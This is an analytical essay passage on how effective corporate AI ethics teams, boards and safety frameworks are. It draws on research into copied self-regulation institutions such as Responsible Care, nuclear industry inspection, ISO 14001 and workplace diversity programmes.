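Most people who work on AI ethics in companies belong to internal teams, not boards. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mainly current and former members of such teams, and observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars. They had approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The researchers used the theory of decoupling to examine the gap between what companies announced and what happened in practice.

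Few interviewees described open hostility from colleagues, who mostly liked the idea of ethical AI. But those colleagues had launch dates to meet, and product managers resisted any suggestion that would delay a launch. Teams often didn't ask for an ethics review until they had trained the model, when only small choices remained.

Companies also rewarded what they could measure. One intern at a company that earned money from keeping users engaged had to prove that the company would lose more by ignoring a harm than by slowing users down. He never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations made ethics work even harder, because ethics workers relied on personal relationships and had to rebuild them each time. The intern had three bosses in three months.

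Ethics staff succeeded mainly by persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams build a better product. This approach worked with some teams and failed with others, so the same problem might be fixed in one product and ignored in another. Relying on persuasion also put individuals at risk. One interviewee resigned after realising that he might have to become a whistleblower without any protection, and several said that people from marginalised groups faced the most pressure. Ali and colleagues concluded that companies had not really reformed their structures, but that it was too simple to call all of the work ethics washing, since some interventions did happen.

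For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics workers at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. They asked separately whether ethics work had become routine and whether it changed products, which is close to the distinction between outputs and outcomes.

At the more advanced companies, product teams routinely had to document risks and pass several reviews before a release, as they did for privacy and security. Some ethics teams had built their fairness measures into the software that engineers already used for experiments. But ethics workers had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because a fix, unlike a measurement, may remove a feature or delay a launch. At a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, a scientist was told that there were three months until the product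 shipped and that "it doesn't matter what you find".

Another negotiation ended better. Before the launch of one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team kept the disputed feature, which it wanted to sell, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. The ethics team had a partial effect, though the product team made the final decision.

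Ethics teams tended to win changes with one of three arguments: that a law required the change, that it would improve the product, or that the company was already in a public crisis. One interviewee said that a single lawyer citing regulation could override any number of unhappy executives. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get work done if it hurt the product's results and there was no legal risk. Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's habit of releasing the simplest workable version of a product.

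This pattern fits the pressure and self-interest explanation better than the other two, because companies did the work thoroughly where someone outside could penalise them and cut it back elsewhere. However, the ethics workers interviewed may overstate both the importance of their advice and the stubbornness of the people who rejected it, and neither group of researchers examined the products. Both studies took place before most of the safety frameworks existed.

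### More formal, but still short of priority

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build or manage AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, fairness testing usually depended on one motivated employee or followed a public scandal, and many developers had never done it. From about 2023, researchers began to find specialist jobs, written company policies and regular testing. For some employees, good documentation had become a performance target.

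Some of this change could come from differences in who the studies interviewed. One study in the review avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they too thought companies had begun to treat AI ethics as more important. This fits the idea that a structure can become more substantial after a company adopts it.

More than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest to the most recent, reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of staff, time and money, and start-ups were worse off than large companies. Some employees feared that the new documents would become a box-ticking exercise. Companies had added procedures without settling whose view would prevail when a procedure delayed a product.

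The review is limited by the 161 studies it covers. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of them, and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia. Researchers know a great deal about what employees say but very little about whether a company with an ethics team causes less harm than a similar company without one. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them unusual knowledge of the subject but also a stake in how the industry appears.

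Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He found that each had visible principles and review processes, which lost influence as the companies hurried to release generative AI, and he blamed competition. He called this ethics suppression to distinguish it from ethics washing, in which a company may never have intended its ethics office to matter. Suppression can weaken an office that once had influence.

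The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is weak. Frimpong worked alone from public documents, without interviews or internal records. He chose companies that faced strong competition and already had a public controversy over how they governed AI, so he had no calmer company to compare them with. His theory is also hard to test, because he treated Microsoft as a case of the same risk as Google and OpenAI even though he found less sign of conflict there.

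### When policies and practice go together

The best evidence on the other side comes from product managers, whom ethics workers usually had to persuade. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs who used generative AI at work. About 80% of respondents had taken at least one step towards using it responsibly. The most common step, taken by 47%, was protecting private data. Only 14% had taken part in adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

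Survey respondents were more likely to report each of the eight practices if their company had principles for responsible AI, a policy on generative AI, or leaders committed to responsible AI. This held after the researchers controlled for company size and industry. Respondents whose companies had principles had about seven times the odds of reporting that they took training in responsible AI, and 1.8 times the odds of reporting that they protected private data, compared with those whose companies had none. Those whose companies had a generative AI policy had more than 14 times the odds of reporting adversarial testing.

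Smith and colleagues describe these odds ratios as increases in likelihood, which overstates the large ones. For example, if 5% of people at companies without a policy took part in adversarial testing, odds 14 times as high would mean that about 43% did so at companies with one. That is roughly nine times the share, which is still a very large difference.

The survey found a connection between companies' principles and policies and what employees did, which counts against the most cynical view, that these documents are only for show. It does not show that writing a policy changes behaviour, because a company that takes AI risks seriously may publish principles, write a policy and pay for testing all for the same reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that companies may introduce some of these things as a package.

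Each respondent also reported both their company's policies and their own conduct. Someone who has taken the training is more likely to know that a policy exists, and someone proud of their employer may exaggerate both the policies and their own conduct. Nearly a quarter of the respondents worked in product marketing, and many only used AI tools that others had built, so the survey provides little evidence about developers of the most advanced models. Google funded the research. A more convincing study would follow companies from before they adopted a policy until well afterwards, and check their testing records instead of asking employees.

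Ethics workers had seen product managers as the people who decide, but in the interviews the product managers saw themselves as upholding standards set by more senior managers. Some assumed that another team had already checked the product. If engineers defer to product managers, who defer to executives, an ethics team can persuade everyone it meets and still not reach the person who can delay a launch.

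### What separated the bodies that changed decisions

| | Authority | Independence | Access | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google's external council** | Advice only | Outsiders, but Google could close it | Four meetings a year planned | Members unpaid | Closed after nine days |
| **Axon's board** | Advice only | Outsiders | Two official meetings a year; not consulted on the drone plan | Members paid | Nine of eleven resigned |
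| **Meta's Oversight Board** | Binding on individual posts | Helps choose its own members | Depends largely on what Meta shares | A trust, funded years ahead | Overrules Meta on posts |
| **Internal ethics teams** | Usually advice; some have a role in release reviews | Employees whom the company can dismiss | Closer to the work, but often late or incomplete | Often small and vulnerable to cuts | Some changes to products, unevenly |

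These cases differ most clearly in how much authority the board or team had. Google's council and Axon's board both had outside members, and Axon paid its members, but neither could require the company to do anything. Internal teams changed products most reliably when they had the backing of a law, a senior executive or a compulsory release review.

Reviewers who are more independent of a company tend to have less access to it. Outsiders can criticise a company without risking their salaries, but they see mainly what it chooses to show them. Employees know more but are easier to remove. Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two leading AI ethics researchers, ended with both out of the company, and in 2022 Twitter fired most of its ethical AI team. Even employees can lack access. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had to write programs to collect a product's answers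 because the product team would not provide a proper way to test it.

Funding seems to matter mainly because it lets an ethics board or team survive long enough to use whatever authority it has. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the interviews and others after. Meta cannot easily cut off its Oversight Board's funding during a dispute, because it has already paid into the board's trust.

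These conclusions come from a few boards and many interviews, and any two of the boards differ in more than one respect. A company that gives away authority may also have been more willing to listen in the first place. Formal authority can also go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let it elect some of the company's directors, which is legally stronger than Meta's contract, but there is no public example of the trust forcing Anthropic to change a decision about a model.

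Self-interest probably explains why companies rarely grant binding authority, and where they do grant it. Meta gives outsiders the final say over individual posts, where an unwelcome ruling does the company little harm. No leading AI company is known to have given outsiders the final say over the launch of a model.

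## Whether copied institutions work in other fields

Organisations in other fields adopted one another's structures long enough ago for researchers to have measured what followed, including toxic emissions, promotions, profits and teacher absences. Their results can test the common inference that an AI safety institution founded by imitation is unlikely to work.

The cleanest test would compare organisations that copied a practice with ones that worked out their own. The hospital study by Westphal, Gulati and Shortell came close by comparing hospitals that adapted quality management with hospitals that took the standard version. Most researchers have asked the looser question of whether a practice that spread because organisations were expected to adopt it produced the promised results. If it didn't, copying may have spoiled a good practice, or the practice may never have been any good.

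### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that people who lived far from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had a version of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

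The programme had six codes containing more than 100 practices. It required managers to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan and train their staff, but not to reach a set level of performance (Coglianese and Nash, 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). AI companies' safety frameworks work in much the same way. Each chemical company graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

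In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) suggested that the coercive, mimetic and normative pressures that make organisations alike might also improve them. Executives could shame a laggard at a private meeting, members could teach one another how to cut waste, and new values could take hold. But companies might also join a self-regulation programme to hide poor performance. For example, a town's restaurants might agree on a window sticker for clean kitchens and let each owner decide whether to display it. The owner of the dirtiest kitchen would gain the most from the sticker, and customers who used to compare kitchens would see the same sticker everywhere.

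To find out which happened, King and Lenox used the toxic release reports that American factories must file by law. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and products, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

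Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join the programme. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in one analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, membership made no detectable difference. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but it was non-members whose reductions sped up after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it.

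The comparison has weaknesses. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately, and the analysis explained only a small part of the variation between companies. It also left out accidents, which were too rare to be a useful measure of any one company.

Two later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, both published in 2013 and covering 1988 to 2001, give a more mixed picture of the copied programme. Members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme, but membership reduced accidents by roughly two thirds. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

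The industry eventually changed the programme. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it answered the criticism by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with directly contributing to the improvement. King has an interest in that account, but the case is a rare example of an industry redesigning an institution after researchers published a bad result.

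### Admiration without better performance

Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, tested whether an organisation can gain from a fashionable practice that does not improve its performance. For 100 of the largest American industrial companies, they counted press articles linking each one with quality programmes, work teams or employee empowerment. They also knew from another team's interviews with managers that 36 of the companies had made a serious effort to carry out total quality management.

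Over periods of three, four and five years, the companies that the press linked with these techniques did no better financially than the others. Neither did the 36 that had carried out a quality programme. But the executives and analysts who answered *Fortune*'s annual survey admired such companies more, and thought them more innovative and better managed. Between 1991 and 1995 the reputation scores of the 36 rose by about 0.35 points more than those of the rest, on a measure with a mean of 6.7 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Press coverage added to a company's reputation even after Staw and Epstein allowed for whether the company had carried out a programme. Chief executives of these companies also received higher salaries and bonuses, but no more long-term pay.

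Staw and Epstein's study supports the legitimacy explanation more strongly than most because they measured the gain in standing instead of inferring it. Their results also show who benefits. If an AI company's reputation improves once newspapers associate it with safety, its managers have a reason to publish a framework whether or not the framework prevents anything. But the sample was small and included only very large companies, some of which may have had quality programmes that the interviewers missed.

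MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* describes a similar study of 109 companies. Companies that appeared more often in articles about a technology coming into fashion had better reputations in the following year's survey. Ping Wang, who ran the study, also found that companies that invested in the fashionable technology performed worse at first but better in the long run.

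The broadest evidence comes from Heugens and Lander's 2009 statistical review of research on conformity. It found that organisations that conformed to the accepted model in their field gained legitimacy, as the theory predicts. Their substantive performance was also better on average, although the theory had led many scholars to expect it to be worse. Successful organisations may find it easier to conform, and financial performance is a poor guide to whether a safety body prevents harm. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that conformity usually makes an organisation less effective.

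### Structures that hide a failure

Copying has a worse record in state-building. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for cases where a government adopts the outward form of a capable institution but cannot do what that institution does. In the Solomon Islands, foreign assistance paid for a modern courthouse and jail. The courts used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

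Mozambique's government introduced new finance laws and an advanced information system. On a scale donors use to grade financial management, the country averaged a B for its rules and a C for carrying them out. Officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

The clearest before-and-after figures come from India. In 1996 researchers found 48% of teachers absent in the rural schools they surveyed. In 2001 the government began a national programme that drew on experts from around the world and expanded school budgets, buildings and teacher training. Enrolment rose and many schools got better facilities. When researchers returned in 2008, they again found 48% of teachers absent, according to preliminary figures.

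Pritchett and colleagues also estimated how slowly governments have become more capable. On a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 sixty years after independence, a gain of at most 1.5 points. At that pace, it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's score. On three such measures, the 15 weakest countries would need an average of 672 years to catch up with Singapore.

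These figures show slow progress, but they don't show that copying caused it. Countries do not develop at a steady pace, the scores are based on expert opinion, and Pritchett and colleagues had no comparison group of poor countries that had refused to copy. Their explanation is still useful. An organisation can justify itself by pointing to its results or to its use of international best practice. If funders accept the second justification, nobody inside gains by finding out what would work locally. Funders then give the new organisation tasks that are too demanding for it, which weakens it further.

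Critics of copied institutions accept some copying. A vaccine works in every country, and there are only a few ways to stop hyperinflation. Copying fails more often where the result depends on large numbers of people using their judgement, as in teaching or the courts. An AI safety institute does both kinds of work. It can borrow another institute's testing software almost unchanged, but it has to work out for itself which ministry will act on a worrying result.

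An empty structure can also do harm. MacLean and Behnam (2010), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, studied the financial firm mentioned earlier, whose compliance programme made it look respectable while deceptive selling spread. MacLean and two other colleagues then surveyed 182 people in the pharmaceutical and financial industries for *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*. Employees who saw a gap between the ethics programme and daily practice were more cynical about their employer and reported more unethical behaviour. The survey could not show which came first, since people who already distrust their employer may be quicker to see a gap. But if the gap does cause these problems, a company that adopts an ethics programme for show may end up worse off than one that adopts none.

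### Inspectors with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. Its first president had commanded the navy's first nuclear submarine, and the navy's way of running reactors strongly influenced the institute. This was copying through professional careers, the kind DiMaggio and Powell called normative.

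In a 1994 book, Joseph Rees judged that the body had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox list how its position differed from that of the chemical industry's programme. It had fewer members, and government regulation limited the competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, stood behind it, and Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry body twice passed its own assessment to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

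Rees's verdict is based on a single case. Every American operator belonged to the body, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the regulator had also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The case does at least show how an inspector with no legal powers of its own can have influence, because a plant manager who ignored its advice had to consider what the regulator would do if it found out.

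ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a factory's effect on the environment, provides a weaker version of the same arrangement. Like Responsible Care, it prescribes procedures rather than a level of pollution, but a factory must pass an outside audit to be certified. In 2005 Potoski and Prakash compared more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, and found that the certified ones cut their emissions faster than the others. They called the standard a "weak sword" because its monitoring and penalties are limited. Factories that were already improving may have been more likely to apply, although Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this.

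The auditor could plausibly explain why this result differs from Responsible Care's, but the companies, the years and the methods differed too.

### Offices that began as symbols

American employers are the best-measured case of organisations adopting a structure to show effort and later seeing real effects from it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without telling employers how to comply. According to the summary of Edelman's research in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, companies tried many responses, and some became standard because they showed effort well.

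Later researchers tested Edelman's 1992 argument that such symbols could go on to change practice. Konrad and colleagues studied more than a hundred organisations and found that practices which took explicit account of race and sex were associated with better jobs for women and people of colour, even though employers may have adopted them as symbols. Edelman and Petterson found in 1999 that equal-opportunity offices made workforces more diverse only indirectly, by leading employers to expand their recruitment programmes.

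The fullest study is *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006). It combined employers' annual reports to the federal government with a survey of which diversity measures 708 private workplaces had adopted from 1971 to 2002, and when. It compared each workplace before and after it adopted a measure, controlling for other measures, legal pressure and the local labour market. The table gives the change in the odds that a manager came from each group.

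| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
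| Mentoring programmes | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

The relative increases are larger than the percentage-point changes. After an average workplace set up a committee, black women's share of its managers rose from about 1.4% to 1.8%, and white women's from 23% to 26%. Still, measures that made a person or group responsible for progress worked most broadly, while training that aimed to change managers' attitudes did not. Training also did more for white women in workplaces where somebody was responsible for progress than in those where nobody was.

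Federal inspections also helped. After officials reviewed a workplace's employment practices, the odds rose by about 8% for both white women and black men. But the reviews stopped having an effect during the Reagan administration, which favoured deregulation. Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, explain that a president can change how vigorously officials inspect more easily than how judges decide cases.

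The study cannot rule out that companies created committees just when their leaders began to care. It also has no separate results for senior executives, because the federal data put nearly all managers in one category. The gains were also limited. CASBS's *Working law*, a description of Edelman's later book, notes that virtually all companies now have anti-discrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs.

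Dobbin and Kalev (2017), in *Are Diversity Programs Merely Ceremonial?*, argue that executives could not have deliberately picked diversity measures that would change nothing, as the usual account of symbolic compliance supposes, because nobody knew which measures worked. The people who promoted the measures, mainly personnel managers, women executives and sympathetic officials, sincerely wanted change, but they championed training, which failed, and did little for mentoring, which helped. Lawyers who negotiated settlements for employees who had suffered discrimination made similar mistakes. Committees and diversity managers, which scholars had dismissed as symbolic, were effective.

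If Dobbin and Kalev are right, an adopter's motive for copying a structure is a poor guide to its results, and it is better to ask what the structure gives someone the power to do.

### What the successes had in common

The table compares the cases whose results researchers have measured or judged most closely. It gives Responsible Care as it stood before its reform.

| | Outside inspection | Penalty for falling short | Somebody in charge of results | Result |
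|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible Care** | Not required | Expulsion, never used | Each company judged itself | No faster cut in emissions; fewer accidents |
| **Nuclear operators' body** | Yes, by the industry's own inspectors | The regulator could close a plant | The inspection body | Lower accident risk, in Rees's judgement |
| **ISO 14001** | Yes, by private auditors | Loss of the certificate | Varied | Faster cut in emissions |
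| **Diversity committees and staff** | Sometimes, by federal officials | Lawsuits or lost government contracts | Yes | More diverse management |
| **Diversity training alone** | Sometimes, by federal officials | Lawsuits or lost government contracts | No | No gain, and a loss for black women |

Outside inspection and a person with a mandate are the features most consistently associated with success. Strong penalties seem to help but are not always necessary, since ISO 14001 worked with only weak ones. King and Lenox concluded that "informed outsiders" may need to administer the penalties, because a trade association lacks the legal power and independence to punish its own members. King later added that members need a forum where they can revise the rules as the programme grows.

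Emissions were measurable under both ISO 14001, which succeeded, and Responsible Care, which failed, so measurable results alone do not explain success. The chemical association that ran Responsible Care had no rule tying a member's standing to its emissions figures. The table includes only cases with measurable results, because researchers cannot study the others, so we have the least evidence about institutions like those in AI, whose results are hard to measure.

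Insiders' belief in the task is not enough either. The champions of diversity training believed in it. Belief may still be necessary for a structure to last and to affect what people do. Tolbert and Zucker argue that a structure that people display but do not act on has never fully become an institution, because its own members do not think it necessary. Believers will keep a structure running when no inspector is present, but they need somebody to tell them when it is not achieving its purpose.

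This evidence comes from a handful of programmes, most of them American, and the conditions tend to occur together. A government that cares about a problem may send inspectors, threaten penalties and demand figures all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these made a programme work.

### Which of these conditions AI safety bodies meet

| | Institutes | Safety frameworks | Ethics boards and teams |
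|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside inspection** | They inspect companies, mostly by consent | Anthropic has a yearly review of procedure; Illinois will require audits from 2028 | Rare |
| **Penalties** | Only the EU can impose them | Fines in California, and in New York from 2027; EU powers | Almost none |
| **Staff with a mandate** | Yes, to test | Few companies describe who is responsible | Staff, but seldom with authority |
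| **Results outsiders can measure** | Quality of tests, in part | Promises, but not harm prevented | Few |

The institutes' main strength is having staff whose whole job is to find dangers. But their mandate usually stops at testing, and outside the EU no regulator with power over releases is waiting for their findings, as a regulator was in the nuclear industry. Some institutes, including the American one, whose budget has not changed, also risk the overloading that Pritchett and colleagues describe.

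Safety frameworks look most like early Responsible Care. A company sets its own thresholds, applies its own tests and mostly judges its own compliance. The new laws move frameworks only slightly towards the arrangements that worked. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue. Illinois's audits could matter more if auditors look at how well the safeguards work as well as at procedure.

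Ethics teams are the closest match to diversity offices in their origin and in how they spread. Diversity improved most through committees that drew members from different departments and were responsible for progress, and through pressure from officials outside the company. Ethics teams likewise did better when they were part of a compulsory release review or could cite a law than when they had to rely on persuasion.

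### Where the comparisons break down

King and Lenox could compare thousands of factories, and Kalev and colleagues had 708 workplaces. Only twelve companies have an AI safety framework, so one unusual company can change every average. Averages may also be the wrong measure. Pollution adds up across factories, so an industry in which most companies improve does less harm even if a few do not. But a single AI developer could cause a catastrophe with one badly protected model, and the companies that gain the most from looking responsible may have the weakest safeguards.

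Rare harms make it harder to tell whether safety frameworks work. Suppose each of twelve companies has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and frameworks either do nothing or halve that chance. All twelve would get through ten years without a disaster 30% of the time if frameworks did nothing, and 55% of the time if they halved the risk. A clean record would be less than twice as likely with useful frameworks as with useless ones, so it would be weak evidence that frameworks work.

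Bhopal and Three Mile Island also happened before the industries created their programmes, so managers knew what they were trying to prevent. The founders of AI safety institutions have had to imagine the disasters they want to prevent, so they may take a danger less seriously or prepare for the wrong one.

Severe risks can help by giving companies a shared interest in safety. A disaster at one nuclear plant threatened every operator, as the title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests. Lenox (2004) makes the general point in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a whole industry often suffers when its members fail to regulate themselves. AI companies are in a similar position, since one company's catastrophe could bring strict rules for all of them. But AI developers compete much harder with one another than nuclear operators did, and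 a developer that slows down may lose customers long before any disaster shows that it was right.

AI also changes faster than the industries these studies describe. King and Lenox could use one measure from 1987 to 1996 because the toxicity of each chemical stayed the same. The chemical industry took thirteen years after starting Responsible Care to announce that outsiders would verify part of it, while Anthropic's policy reached its ninth version in about three years. By the end of a ten-year study of today's safety frameworks, the documents and models it described would no longer be in use.
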